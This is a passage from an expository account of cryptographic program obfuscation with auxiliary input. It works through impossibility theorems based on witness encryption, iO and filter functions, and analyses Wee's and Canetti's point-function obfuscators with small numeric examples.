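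Both statements also cover weak obfuscators. The theorem does not determine which statement is true, but it relies on no unproved assumption, whereas the 2001 result needed one-way functions. Obfuscating the point-filter functions of even one NP-complete language would rule out obfuscating any PRF with this level of security, so anyone who hoped to obfuscate PRFs this way had to hope that point-filter functions were impossible to obfuscate.

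Kalai's doctoral thesis, *Attacks on the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm and Program Obfuscation* (2006), gives the full proof, which shows why the point-filter obfuscator must itself withstand dependent auxiliary input. Kalai replaces the 101 codes in the statement with high-entropy values, then treats the simulator as an attacker on the obfuscated point-filter function. The attacker receives C as auxiliary input because it has to answer the simulator's queries to C. The replacement values in the point-filter function may depend on C. If the obfuscator is secure even then, the attacker can do little better than submit candidate programs to the point-filter function, and almost certainly no program of 10,000 bits matches the new values.

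Goldwasser and Kalai did not settle whether point-filter functions can be obfuscated, but they connected the question to hard-core predicates for NP languages. Such a predicate is, roughly, a bit that is easy to compute from any witness for a statement, and anyone who can predict it noticeably better than chance can also find a witness. If such a predicate exists, the obfuscator can use its value to mask b, storing b unchanged if the value is 0 and flipped if it is 1. A user with a witness can recompute the value and recover b, while someone who reads the code finds only the masked bit. Kalai proved in her thesis that this gives a weak obfuscator secure with dependent auxiliary input for that language's point-filter functions.

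### The attack with witness encryption

Witness encryption does almost exactly what the obfuscated point-filter function had to do. *How to Run Turing Machines on Encrypted Data* (2013) connected point-filter functions to an "extractable" variant of witness encryption, in which anyone who can learn something about the message must in effect have a witness, even when the statement is true. This variant would be enough to obfuscate point-filter functions with dependent auxiliary input. The either/or theorem would then imply that no class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can be obfuscated with such input.

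Cohn, Goldwasser and Kalai (2013) showed in *A Note on the Impossibility of Obfuscation* that essentially the 2005 proof works with ordinary witness encryption, so the strong requirement of extractability is unnecessary. Their Theorem 4.1, which is also the first impossibility theorem in Bitansky and colleagues, states that if a witness encryption scheme exists for an NP-complete language, then no class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has an average-case VBB obfuscator (where the circuit is drawn at random) with dependent auxiliary input.

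Let m be the maximum length of the obfuscated program, here 10,000 bits. The definition of pseudo-entropy supplies a set I on which the function's values look as if they had at least m + n bits of min-entropy. In the example n is 100. Whoever prepares the auxiliary input proceeds as follows:

1. **List the values.** They run C on the 101 names in I and write down the codes in order. The list is 10,100 bits long, a little over a kilobyte.
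2. **Form the statement.** It reads "some program of at most m bits produces these values on I". To check a proposed witness, a computer measures the program's length, runs it 101 times and compares the results with the list. This takes polynomial time, so the statement belongs to an NP language, and a witness encryption scheme for an NP-complete language can handle it. (The published definition of this language uses a different letter for the length limit, but the proof needs m.)
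3. **Encrypt a bit.** They toss a coin to choose b and encrypt b to the statement.
4. **Hand over the ciphertext.** This ciphertext is the auxiliary input z, and both the attacker and the simulator receive it.

The attacker uses O(C) as the witness without having to understand its gates. O(C) is 10,000 bits long and produces the right 101 codes, so the decryption algorithm accepts it and returns b, except with negligible probability.

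An obfuscator can't avoid this attack by producing longer programs, because both m and I can grow to match. Cohn and colleagues do not require the obfuscator to be efficient, so their theorem rules out the existence of a secure obfuscated program, however long it would take to find.

### Why the simulator fails

Witness encryption guarantees secrecy only for false statements, and the statement in z is true because O(C) is a witness. This guarantee by itself therefore doesn't show that someone without a short program cannot decrypt z. To show this, the proof replaces the true statement with a false one in a way that the simulator cannot detect.

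Suppose some simulator S, given z and query access to C, guesses b correctly 51% of the time. One can use S to build a distinguisher D for the sealed box, which contains either the real code generator or a copy with random values on I. D does the following:

- It queries the box on the 101 names and lists the answers.
- It forms the statement that some program of at most 10,000 bits produces those answers.
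- It tosses a coin to choose b and encrypts b to the statement.
- It runs S on the ciphertext, using the box to answer any queries S makes.
- It checks whether S guessed b, which it can do because it chose b itself.

If the box contains the real generator, S is in the situation it was designed for, so it guesses b correctly 51% of the time.

If the values on I are random, the list consists of 10,100 random bits. By the counting argument, with shorter programs padded to 10,000 bits, the chance that some program of at most 10,000 bits produces the list is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The statement is therefore almost certainly false, in which case witness encryption guarantees that no efficient algorithm, including S, can guess b with probability noticeably above 50%. S's queries to the box don't help, because the box contains no information about b.

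The success rate in D's test is therefore 51% with one box and about 50% with the other. D is efficient, since it makes 101 queries, encrypts one bit and runs S once. But no efficient algorithm can distinguish a PRF from a copy with random values on I, so S cannot exist.

The same argument works for any class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy and any advantage that is not negligible. The replacement values then have at least m + n bits of min-entropy, so the statement about them is true with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. Cohn and colleagues state the conclusion as Claim 4.5: for every efficient S,

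Pr[S^C(z) = b] ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount.

The attacker finds b almost every time, so the gap between attacker and simulator is about one half. The opponent chooses a fixed z in the definition of VBB security, while here a coin toss and the randomness of the encryption determine z. This difference doesn't matter, because a simulator that succeeded for every fixed z would also succeed for a random one.

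Ordinary witness encryption is enough because the proof can establish the real ciphertext's security indirectly, by showing that S would behave almost the same way with a ciphertext that certainly hides b. If S could recover b from the real ciphertext, its success would reveal which box D had.

### Decryption programs

Goldwasser and Kalai's Theorem 11 is another either/or result, but it concerns decryption programs instead of the classes with high pseudo-entropy. These programs may return only error messages on inputs fixed in advance, so Kalai's proof chooses the inputs after the key.

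Suppose an obfuscated decryption program is 10,000 bits long. We encrypt 1,200 different messages of equal length and shuffle the message-ciphertext pairs. The statement is "some program of at most 10,000 bits turns this list of ciphertexts into this list of messages". The obfuscated decryption program is a witness, so it unlocks the secret bit as before.

In the second half of the proof, Kalai keeps the ciphertexts in place and randomly reorders the messages. If the encryption is secure, an observer can't tell that the lists no longer match. The argument now relies on the random order, as the PRF argument relied on unpredictable outputs. There are more than 2¹⁰⁵⁰⁰ possible orders for 1,200 messages, but programs of 10,000 bits can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. The chance that some 10,000-bit program turns the ciphertexts into the reordered messages is therefore below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

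The 2005 paper states this theorem for every secure encryption scheme, but the thesis, which contains the proof, limits it to schemes with a stronger property called CCA2 security. In such a scheme, a message stays secret even from an attacker who can have any ciphertext decrypted except the message's own. The proof needs this property because the simulator can query the decryption program, and those queries must not reveal which message belongs to which ciphertext.

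The argument also covers Alice's mail filter if her encryption scheme is CCA2-secure. The chosen messages must all begin with "subject:travel" so that the filter decrypts them. Ordinary witness encryption should be able to replace the obfuscated point-filter function here too, since the proof again ends with a statement that is almost certainly false. The 2014 theorem itself covers only classes with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy.

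### Who can make the ciphertext, and what it can contain

The person who prepares z gets the list of codes from 101 ordinary queries, and otherwise needs only a public encryption algorithm, a coin and an upper limit on the length of O(C). A customer who could order codes for 101 names could make z without the company's key or any copy of its program. Cohn and colleagues note that the theorem therefore holds even if z must be efficiently computable with query access to the function.

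The bit that leaks in this version is the customer's own coin toss, which is unrelated to the company's key. An attacker who decrypts it learns nothing about how the generator works, so this particular z does no harm to a company that cares only about its key. VBB security still fails, because O(C) and z together reveal a bit that z and queries to C do not.

The ciphertext can also contain π(C) instead of a random bit, as Cohn and colleagues show in Remark 4.6, where π is any yes-or-no property of the hidden function that query access does not reveal. For the code generator, π(C) might be the first bit of the PRF key. The attacker learns that bit by decrypting z with O(C), while a simulator with z and query access cannot learn it. Whoever makes this ciphertext must already know π(C). The customer with 101 codes can't make it, since by assumption queries do not reveal the property, but the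 company or a thief who had stolen the key could.

The simulator still fails. Suppose some S could find the first bit of the key from this ciphertext and queries. Someone with only query access could then encrypt a random bit to the same statement and give that ciphertext to S. By Claim 4.5, S cannot distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, and a short calculation shows that it would find the first bit of the key just as often, on average, as with the genuine ciphertext. That person would then learn the bit from queries alone, contradicting the assumption that queries do not reveal it.

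The choice of π is otherwise unrestricted, so for each secret that queries protect, there is a z that exposes it. Someone who knew a 128-bit key could encrypt each of its bits to the same statement, and anyone with the obfuscated program could then recover the whole key.

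## The attack when the extra information is fixed before the function is chosen

The witness-encryption attack needs a list of 101 codes, which nobody can make until the company has chosen its key. The company could try to stop the attack by limiting who sees the codes, or anything else that depends on the key. That would not protect against an auxiliary input prepared before the key existed. Goldwasser and Kalai argue that careful design may keep related information away from an attacker, but that unrelated information will probably always exist.

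An attack with unrelated information is harder to build because z is prepared before the company draws its key. Whoever prepares z does not know which codes the program will produce, so they cannot encrypt a bit to a statement about those codes. They also cannot put a fact about the key in z. The same z has to work for whichever key the company draws.

Goldwasser and Kalai found such an attack in 2005 for a restricted family called filter functions. Bitansky and colleagues extended it in 2014 to every class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, but they had to assume that a form of iO exists.

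### Filter functions

A filter function gives its answers only to people who can prove something. It combines an ordinary function C with an NP language L. Its input is a statement x together with a proposed witness w:

C^L(x, w) = C(x) if w is a witness for x, and an error symbol otherwise.

Goldwasser and Kalai compare this to a certification authority. Each user's public identity is a pair of numbers (N, y), and only the legitimate user knows a square root of y modulo N. The authority signs a certificate for (N, y) only when someone presents that square root. Here C is the authority's signing function, the statement is "y has a square root modulo N", and the root is the witness.

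Unlike a point-filter function, a filter function takes any statement as input, and its secret is the whole function C instead of a single bit.

Their Theorem 8 states that the class of filter functions C^L has no obfuscator that is secure with independent auxiliary input, not even a weak one, if three conditions hold:

- L is NP-complete, like the language of satisfiable formulas.
- C is strongly unpredictable. For every input x, someone who can query a randomly drawn C everywhere except at x has only a negligible chance of guessing C(x).
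- C has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy on true statements, meaning that the set I can consist entirely of members of L.

The third condition restricts I to true statements because a filter function returns only errors on false ones. PRFs meet the second and third conditions if their outputs are too long to guess, and so do the encryption and signature schemes that take their coins from a secret PRF. The square-root language in the certification example is not believed to be NP-complete, so the theorem does not cover the authority as described. It would cover an authority that signed a formula for anyone who presented a solution to it.

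### Using one filter function to unlock another

Suppose the software company now publishes a filtered code generator. The program takes a formula and a proposed solution, and prints a 100-bit code for the formula if the solution is correct. Its obfuscated version, O(C^L), is again 10,000 bits long. The set I consists of 101 formulas, and W lists one solution for each.

Goldwasser and Kalai drew a second function K at random from the same class as C and obfuscated its filtered version K^L with the same obfuscator. The auxiliary input z consists of I, W and O(K^L), where O(K^L) can be produced before C is chosen. An obfuscated point-filter function would not work as auxiliary input here, because it depends on C and hiding its secret bit would require a further assumption.

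The attacker holds O(C^L) and z, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run O(C^L) on the 101 formulas and their solutions, and list the codes.
2. Write down the statement "some program of at most 10,000 bits produces these codes from these formulas and solutions", and translate it into a formula x\*.
3. Translate O(C^L), which is a witness for the statement, into a solution of x\*.
4. Enter x\* and its solution into O(K^L), which prints K(x\*).

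Nobody needed to know the codes when preparing z, because K assigns a value to every formula, including whichever x\* turns up later. (The formula x\* is much longer than the formulas in I, so K^L is a member of the class with longer inputs.)

A simulator with query access to C^L can carry out the first two steps because it has the solutions in W. It then has the formula x\* but no short program that it could translate into a solution, so O(K^L) returns an error.

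The value K(x\*) is 100 bits long, while VBB security concerns yes-or-no facts. Kalai handles this in her thesis by adding a random string r to the auxiliary input and asking whether the number of positions where r and K(x\*) both have a 1 is odd. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin had shown in 1989 that anyone who can predict this parity noticeably better than chance for random r can recover the whole string. A simulator that could answer the yes-or-no question could therefore find K(x\*).

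### Why queries do not reveal K(x\*)

The 2005 conference paper gives only the idea of the proof, for lack of space. The full proof is in Kalai's thesis (Theorem 28). The proof assumes that the obfuscator O is secure and that some simulator finds K(x\*) in, say, one case out of 1,000, and derives a contradiction.

The first step replaces the 101 codes with random values. The simulator must still succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Otherwise, one could use its success rate to distinguish real codes from random ones, and the class would lack the pseudo-entropy that the theorem requires.

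Next, Kalai treats the simulator as an attacker on the other program, O(K^L). This attacker's auxiliary input consists of C, the formulas, their solutions and the random codes, none of which depends on K. By assumption, O protects K^L against attackers with independent auxiliary input, so there must be a second simulator that has only query access to K^L and still finds K(x\*) at least once in 2,000 attempts.

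But K is strongly unpredictable, so the only realistic way to find K(x\*) from queries is to request it directly, and K^L returns it only if the query includes a solution of x\*. The second simulator must therefore find a solution about once in 2,000 attempts. Translating this solution back gives a program of at most 10,000 bits that produces 10,100 random bits. By the counting argument, such a program exists with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which contradicts the simulator finding one about once in 2,000 attempts.

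The proof translates witnesses from programs to solutions and back. Kalai notes that most known NP-complete languages allow this, though not every NP-complete language does, and she assumes that L does.

Bob holds obfuscated signing programs from Alice and Carol, whose keys are unrelated. Carol's program can give him something new, even though he could choose a key of his own and make a program just like it. Kalai explains that this is because the leaked fact depends on both keys. If Bob makes the second program himself, he knows its key K and can compute K(x\*) from the codes without a solution of x\*. Someone with only query access to Alice's program could do the same, so there is no gap between attacker and simulator. The gap appears only when someone else made the second program and kept its key secret.

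### In what sense the theorem is unconditional

Goldwasser and Kalai stress that their theorem requires no hardness assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions. Their either/or theorem involved two different classes and left open which one has no obfuscator. In Theorem 8, the program under attack and the program that hides K come from the same class. An obfuscator that worked for this class would also hide K, and the attack would then succeed, so no such obfuscator exists.

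The theorem applies to every class that meets the three conditions, but it doesn't prove that any such class exists. The examples are PRFs and schemes that use them, and nobody has proved that PRFs exist, since a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. But anyone who proposes to obfuscate a filtered PRF already assumes that the PRF exists, so applying the theorem there requires no further assumption.

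This attack does not apply to the company's original code generator, which prints a code for any name without asking for proof. It fails there because the second program would have no filter either. Anyone, including the simulator, could enter x\* into an obfuscated plain PRF and read off K(x\*).

### The attack on every class with high pseudo-entropy

Bitansky and colleagues attacked functions without a filter by putting the lock into the auxiliary input and protecting it with iO. Their Theorem 4.2 states that if iO exists for a certain class of programs built from puncturable PRFs, then no class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has an average-case VBB obfuscator with independent auxiliary input. Four of the seven authors had posted an earlier form of this result in October 2013.

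Return to the original code generator C, with 101 customer names in I, 100-bit codes and an obfuscated program of 10,000 bits. Whoever prepares z draws a key s for a puncturable PRF called G_s, which turns a string of 10,100 bits into a single bit. They then write a program, here called the evaluator, that contains s and the list of names. The evaluator takes any program of 10,000 bits as input and does the following:

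1. It runs that program on the 101 names.
2. It joins the results into one string x of 10,100 bits.
3. It outputs G_s(x).

The auxiliary input z is an iO obfuscation of the evaluator. Making it requires only the design the company will use and an upper limit on the length of the obfuscated program. The same z works against every company that later adopts this design and keeps its obfuscated program within the limit.

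The attacker runs z on O(C). Since O(C) produces the right codes, z outputs G_s(C(I)), where C(I) is the 101 codes joined together. The attack always works, and the attacker doesn't need to understand either program.

A simulator can obtain all 10,100 bits of C(I) with 101 queries, so it has the string to which G_s should be applied. But z accepts only 10,000-bit programs, and a table of the codes is 100 bits too long to fit in one. If z accepted the codes directly, the simulator would do as well as the attacker.

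It remains to show that the simulator can't get the bit in some other way, for instance by extracting s from the code of z. Suppose a simulator S does find it 51% of the time, or more generally that

Pr[S^C(z) = G_s(C(I))] ≥ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is not negligible. The proof changes the simulator's situation in three steps, and S cannot react to any of them.

### Replacing the codes

The first change gives S query access to a modified generator, C∘Y. C∘Y returns the random values Y on the 101 names and agrees with C everywhere else. S should now find the bit G_s(Y).

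If S did noticeably worse after this change, a distinguisher could use it to tell the two generators apart, much as in the witness-encryption proof. The distinguisher draws its own key s, obfuscates the evaluator instead of encrypting a bit, and checks whether S finds the value of G_s on the 101 answers. Telling the generators apart would contradict the pseudo-entropy of the class, so S must still succeed about 51% of the time.

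The distinguisher has to run iO in this test, so iO must be efficient. An inefficient iO would be easy to build, because it could search for the alphabetically first program of the right size that computes the given function. As in the witness-encryption theorem, the obfuscator O under attack need not be efficient, whereas Goldwasser and Kalai considered only efficient obfuscators.

### Puncturing the key

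The second change replaces s in the evaluator with a key punctured at Y, which gives the correct value of G_s on every string except Y. If the program the evaluator runs produces Y, the evaluator outputs 0.

The two evaluators can differ only on a 10,000-bit program that outputs the 10,100 random bits of Y. Such a program exists with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If none exists, the evaluators agree on every input, so testing cannot tell them apart. This step relies only on counting, so it holds even against a simulator with unlimited computing power, as long as the simulator can only run the evaluators and not read their code.

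The codes have to be replaced before the key is punctured. The real string C(I) has a short program that produces it, namely O(C). If the key were punctured at C(I), the evaluator would output a fixed 0 on O(C), where the original outputs G_s(C(I)), so the two would no longer compute the same function.

### Swapping the obfuscated programs

S has the code of z, however, and the punctured evaluator has different code from the original. The third change replaces an obfuscation of the original evaluator with an obfuscation of the punctured one. The two evaluators almost certainly compute the same function, so iO guarantees that no efficient observer can tell which one was obfuscated, even given s, Y and both source programs. Such an observer could run S on the obfuscated program and check whether S found G_s(Y), so a noticeable drop in S's success would break iO.

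The guarantee applies only to programs of equal size, and a punctured key is much longer than an ordinary one. In the tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, a key punctured at a 10,100-bit string contains one value for each of the 10,100 levels of the tree. If each value is 128 bits, the punctured key is about 1.3 million bits long, compared with 128 bits for the original key. Whoever prepares z must therefore pad the evaluator to the size of the punctured version before obfuscating it. The punctured version is needed only in the proof.

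After the three changes,

Pr[S^(C∘Y)(obfuscated punctured evaluator) = G_s(Y)] ≥ 1/2 + ε − a negligible amount.

S now finds G_s(Y) about 51% of the time, although everything it has could be made from C, Y and a key punctured at Y. By the definition of a puncturable PRF, G_s(Y) looks like a coin toss to anyone with only that information. S would break the puncturable PRF, so no such simulator exists. The conclusion, Claim 4.7, is that for every efficient S,

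Pr[S^C(z) = G_s(C(I))] ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount.

The attacker always finds the bit, so the gap is about one half. This is large enough to rule out weak obfuscators as well.

### What the attacker learns

The attacker learns the single bit G_s(C(I)), which has no meaning outside this construction. The bit depends only on the 101 codes, which anyone with query access can get, and the key s, which has nothing to do with the company. The attacker therefore learns nothing about the company's key from the bit that they could not learn from the codes alone. Having the bit does show that the attacker had a short program for the codes, since query access would not have been enough to find the bit.

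The attack with dependent auxiliary input can do more damage, because its ciphertext can contain a secret property of C. The two attacks compare as follows:

| | Dependent auxiliary input (Theorem 4.1) | Independent auxiliary input (Theorem 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| What z depends on | The values of the hidden function on I | The public class and a limit on program length |
| What is assumed | Witness encryption for an NP-complete language | iO for a class of programs built from puncturable PRFs |
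| What the attacker learns | A random bit, or any yes-or-no property of C that queries do not reveal | The bit G_s(C(I)) |
| Which functions fall | Every class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy | Every class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy |

An iO for all circuits would provide both assumptions. Theorem 8 needs neither of them, but it applies only to filter functions.

### Attackers with no auxiliary input

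Even if a company claims only ordinary VBB security, and nobody has prepared a z for its design, Theorem 4.2 limits what that claim can mean. The definition guarantees that every attacker has a matching simulator, but it doesn't guarantee a way to find one. Bitansky and colleagues point out that when an obfuscator's security rests on a hard mathematical problem, someone might break the obfuscator in practice without giving anyone an algorithm for the problem, because nobody knows how to turn the attack into a simulator.

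They therefore consider a stronger definition with a universal simulator, a single efficient algorithm that receives the code of any attacker, has query access to C, and does as well as that attacker does with O(C). Cohn, Goldwasser and Kalai (2013) had connected this definition to auxiliary input in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with a Universal Simulator*, before the two groups merged their papers.

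In the average case, where the circuit is drawn at random, an obfuscator has a universal simulator if and only if it is secure with independent auxiliary input. Given a universal simulator, one can simulate an attacker with auxiliary input z by writing z into the attacker's code and giving the result to the simulator. Conversely, security with independent auxiliary input provides a simulator for the attacker that runs its auxiliary input as a program. Since that input can be the code of any other attacker, this simulator is universal. Yair Oren proved the corresponding fact for zero-knowledge proofs in 1987.

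Combined with Theorem 4.2, this means that if the required iO exists, no class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has an average-case VBB obfuscator with a universal simulator. The attacker is an ordinary program with z written into its code, and a universal simulator would have to extract the bit from that code, which Claim 4.7 rules out. A PRF could still have ordinary VBB security, where the simulator for this attacker may have s built in, but only if no efficient procedure turns attackers into their simulators.

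## What is and is not ruled out for point functions

The attacks described so far need a long list of outputs that nobody can predict or compress, so they do not work against a password checker, which outputs 0 almost everywhere. No theorem shows that ordinary point functions, which output a single bit, are impossible to obfuscate when the attacker has auxiliary input, even though the titles of the 2005 and 2014 papers both mention the impossibility of obfuscation with auxiliary input.

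Every obfuscator for point functions remains secure when the auxiliary input is independent of the password. Auxiliary input that depends on the password can break one known obfuscator, but another remains secure under a strong assumption. An impossibility result for multi-bit point functions, which output a long secret string when given the right password, assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists.

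### Information unrelated to the password

Theorem 14 of Goldwasser and Kalai states that any obfuscator for point functions that is secure without auxiliary input is also secure with independent auxiliary input. The same is true of weak obfuscators.

This does not follow for functions in general, but for point functions a simple simulator works for every z. It picks its own random password x′, obfuscates a checker for x′, and runs the attacker on that program and z, without ever querying the real checker.

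This works because z can be treated as part of the attacker's code. Ordinary VBB security then guarantees that a simulator S_z exists for this attacker. If the real password is a random 128-bit string, the queries of S_z almost certainly all return 0, so its output can't depend on the password. S_z does about as well as the attacker on every yes-or-no question, so the attacker's output can hardly depend on the password either. The attacker therefore behaves almost the same with a checker for x′ as with the real one. Perhaps nobody could find S_z, but the argument only needs it to exist.

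The theorem applies when the owner draws the password uniformly at random, as the definition of independent auxiliary input requires.

### Signatures that hide their message

In *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (1997), Canetti proposed using point-function obfuscators to sign a document without revealing its contents. IBM, for example, might want to sign its quarterly earnings report now and release the text later. The signature should reveal nothing about the report before its release, and prove afterwards that nobody has changed it.

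Signing a hash of a message is the usual practice, but it does not provably hide the message. A one-way function may reveal half the bits of its input and still be hard to invert. Any deterministic fingerprint also reveals some information about the message, at the very least the fingerprint itself. Canetti therefore used a randomised fingerprint, an obfuscated program O(I_m) that accepts only the message m. The signer publishes O(I_m) with an ordinary signature on it. Anyone who later receives m runs the program on m and checks the signature.

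As with a four-digit PIN, a reader can still find the text by trial if only a few versions of it are plausible.

When the company signs a second message m′, an attacker trying to break O(I_m) also has O(I_m′) as auxiliary input. Goldwasser and Kalai point out that if the messages are uniformly random and independent, Theorem 14 covers this case, and any obfuscator for point functions suffices. But two earnings reports from the same company share much of their text, so the theorem does not apply to them.

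### Recovering a password from Wee's obfuscator

Goldwasser and Kalai did not expect Theorem 14 to extend to dependent auxiliary input. Their example was Hoeteck Wee's obfuscator from *On obfuscating point functions*.

Wee's obfuscator uses a public permutation π, a rule that rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to apply but extremely hard to reverse. To hide a password x, the obfuscator draws 3n random n-bit strings τ₁, τ₂, … and publishes them together with the 3n bits

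⟨x, τ₁⟩, ⟨π(x), τ₂⟩, ⟨π(π(x)), τ₃⟩, …

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is 1 if the number of positions where a and b both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. To check a guess y, the program computes 3n bits from y in the same way and compares them with the published ones. A wrong guess matches each bit with probability one half, so it matches all of them with probability 2⁻³ⁿ. There are fewer than 2²ⁿ pairs of a right and a wrong password, so with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ the random strings distinguish every such pair.

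The security proof assumes that a polynomial-size attacker can reverse π on only polynomially many inputs. An ordinary one-way permutation might be reversible on 2^(n/2) inputs, which is still a negligible fraction of all 2ⁿ. Wee needs the stronger assumption because the simulator carries a list of the passwords that the attacker can recognise from the obfuscated program, and the list must be short enough for the simulator to try each password on the real checker. If none is right, the simulator gives the attacker random bits in place of the published ones.

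Obfuscating point functions requires some strong assumption. A password checker is a circuit, so finding an input it accepts is an instance of circuit satisfiability. Wee shows that if an algorithm could solve this problem much faster than exhaustive search, no obfuscator for point functions would exist, even without auxiliary input.

For their attack, Goldwasser and Kalai choose a random n-bit mask R and use the auxiliary input

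z = (x ⊕ R, π(x) ⊕ R, π(π(x)) ⊕ R, …),

with 3n strings in all. The symbol ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Call the strings in z z₁, z₂ and so on. The attacker has these strings and the obfuscated program, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute ⟨z_j, τ_j⟩ for each j.
2. XOR the result with the j-th published bit. The contribution of the password cancels, leaving ⟨R, τ_j⟩.
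3. Solve the resulting 3n linear equations for the n bits of R.
4. Compute x = z₁ ⊕ R.

For example, let n = 3, x = 101 and R = 011. Let π add 1 to a binary number, with 111 going back to 000. This permutation is easy to reverse, but the attack works in the same way for any π. The obfuscator publishes nine strings and nine bits, of which the first three are enough here:

| j | Hidden string | τ_j | Published bit | z_j | ⟨z_j, τ_j⟩ | Equation for R |
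|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 110 | 1 | 110 | 0 | R₁ ⊕ R₂ = 1 |
| 2 | 110 | 001 | 0 | 101 | 1 | R₃ = 1 |
| 3 | 111 | 011 | 0 | 100 | 0 | R₂ ⊕ R₃ = 0 |

The second equation gives R₃ = 1, the third then gives R₂ = 1, and the first gives R₁ = 0. So R is 011, and the password is 110 ⊕ 011 = 101. In general, 3n random equations determine R except with probability below 2⁻²ⁿ.

A simulator has z but not the published bits, and its queries are almost certain to return 0, so it has to extract x from z alone. It can XOR neighbouring strings to cancel R and obtain x ⊕ π(x), π(x) ⊕ π(π(x)) and so on, but it gets nothing else of use. By Claim 7.0.2, Wee's obfuscator is not secure with dependent auxiliary input if no efficient algorithm can invert the function that turns x and R into z with more than negligible probability over random x and R. Goldwasser and Kalai only sketch the proof, and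 the condition is an extra assumption about π, separate from Wee's.

The attack breaks this obfuscator but does not rule out point-function obfuscation in general. It works only if whoever prepares z knows π, which is possible here because π is the same for every password. In 2012 Nir Bitansky and Omer Paneth modified the obfuscator to draw a new permutation from a large family each time. They proved, under another new and strong assumption, that this version withstands any auxiliary input from which the password is hard to compute.

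### Canetti's obfuscator

Canetti's 1997 obfuscator uses arithmetic modulo a large prime p for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. To hide x, it picks a random square r modulo p and publishes the pair (r, rˣ). To check a guess y, the program computes rʸ and compares it with rˣ.

With p = 23, for instance, there are 11 nonzero squares, and the password can be any number from 0 to 10. If x = 7 and r = 2, the obfuscator publishes (2, 13), because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. A guess of 5 gives 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the program rejects it. As long as r is not 1, only the right password is accepted. Anyone can find x when p is 23, but with primes hundreds of digits long, no known method recovers a random x from the pair.

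Canetti considered attackers who already have some information f(x) about the password x, and required only that f be uninvertible, meaning that no efficient algorithm can find x from f(x) except with negligible probability. This allows one-way functions and many others. For a long random password, f(x) could be half of its bits. It could also be 0 for every x, which reveals nothing about the password but is not one-way, because every input produces 0. The requirement loses little generality, because if f(x) revealed the password, the simulator could find it too.

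The form of the Diffie–Hellman assumption that many encryption schemes rely on implies that, if x is random, an efficient observer cannot tell the pair (r, rˣ) from two random squares. Under Canetti's strongest variant, this remains true when the observer also has f(x), for any uninvertible f. This variant implies that his obfuscator withstands dependent auxiliary input. Goldwasser and Kalai cite it as a weak obfuscator of this kind.

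The assumption nearly restates the result it is used to prove, so the result is only as credible as the assumption. Canetti described the assumption as strong, said he had been unable to contradict it, and left its viability as an open question. In its favour, he observed that engineers already relied on a similar assumption, since they often used secret exponents of about 200 bits with 1,024-bit primes. This is safe only if knowing that the remaining bits are 0 does not help an attacker.

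### A conflict with grey-box obfuscation

Cryptographers have known since 2016 that Canetti's assumption is false if any obfuscator achieves virtual grey-box obfuscation for all circuits. This relaxation of VBB gives the simulator unlimited computing power but still allows it only polynomially many queries. Some researchers had conjectured that existing iO candidates achieve it for all circuits.

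The proof uses a circuit C_x that takes two squares u and v modulo a prime p, with u not equal to 1, and outputs 1 exactly when v = uˣ. The auxiliary input is a grey-box obfuscation of C_x. To test whether a pair has the form (r, rˣ) or is random, an attacker runs the obfuscated circuit on it. With p = 23 and x = 7, the circuit accepts (2, 13) and (3, 2) but rejects (2, 9). For a large p, it accepts a random pair with only negligible probability.

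This contradicts the assumption only if the obfuscated circuit does not reveal x. If an efficient method could extract x from it, an attacker could run that method, test the answer on the circuit, and so distinguish an obfuscation of C_x from an obfuscation of a circuit that always outputs 0. By grey-box security, a simulator could then distinguish the two circuits with q queries, for some polynomial q. But for any query (u, v), only one exponent makes the answer 1, so when x is random, q queries find a difference with probability at most q divided by the number of squares, even if the simulator has unlimited computing power.

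Canetti's assumption and grey-box obfuscation therefore cannot both hold, but nobody knew which fails. If Canetti's assumption is false, his security proof no longer applies, but point functions might still have other obfuscators that are secure with dependent auxiliary input. The argument depends on the algebra of exponents, and it leaves open whether grey-box obfuscation also conflicts with Wee-style obfuscators.

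Choosing the obfuscator's group (here, the squares modulo p) at random after z is fixed might prevent the attack. The attack can be adapted by giving the circuit a description of the group as a further input, if the circuit can check that the description is valid. For groups without such a check, the assumption remained plausible.

### Publishing many checkers

Security for one obfuscated program does not guarantee security for many. An obfuscator is composable if an attacker with several obfuscated programs learns no more than a simulator that can query all of them.

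Wee's obfuscator fails this test even when all the programs hide the same password. Suppose a company installs a checker for one random 128-bit master password on 148 machines, and obfuscates each copy with fresh randomness. Each copy reveals a random string τ₁ and the bit ⟨x, τ₁⟩, which together give a linear equation in the bits of the password x. An attacker with all 148 copies has 148 equations in 128 unknown bits, and the chance that these don't determine the password is less than one in a million. A simulator that can only submit guesses to the 148 checkers has practically no chance of finding the password.

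This does not break security with auxiliary input, because if 147 of the copies are the auxiliary input, the simulator receives them too and can solve the same equations. Security with auxiliary input therefore does not guarantee composability when the number of programs can grow.

Canetti's obfuscator does better in the master-password example. Given a pair (r, rˣ), anyone can raise both numbers to the same random power and obtain a new pair for the same password. For example, cubing both numbers in (2, 13) modulo 23 gives (8, 12), which is also a pair for the password 7 because 8⁷ leaves remainder 12 when divided by 23. Since attackers can make as many copies as they like, further copies from the company do not help them. Related but different passwords are harder. For these, Bitansky and Canetti (2010) needed a stronger Diffie–Hellman assumption about lists of exponents, and they proved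 only grey-box security when the number of programs grows with n.

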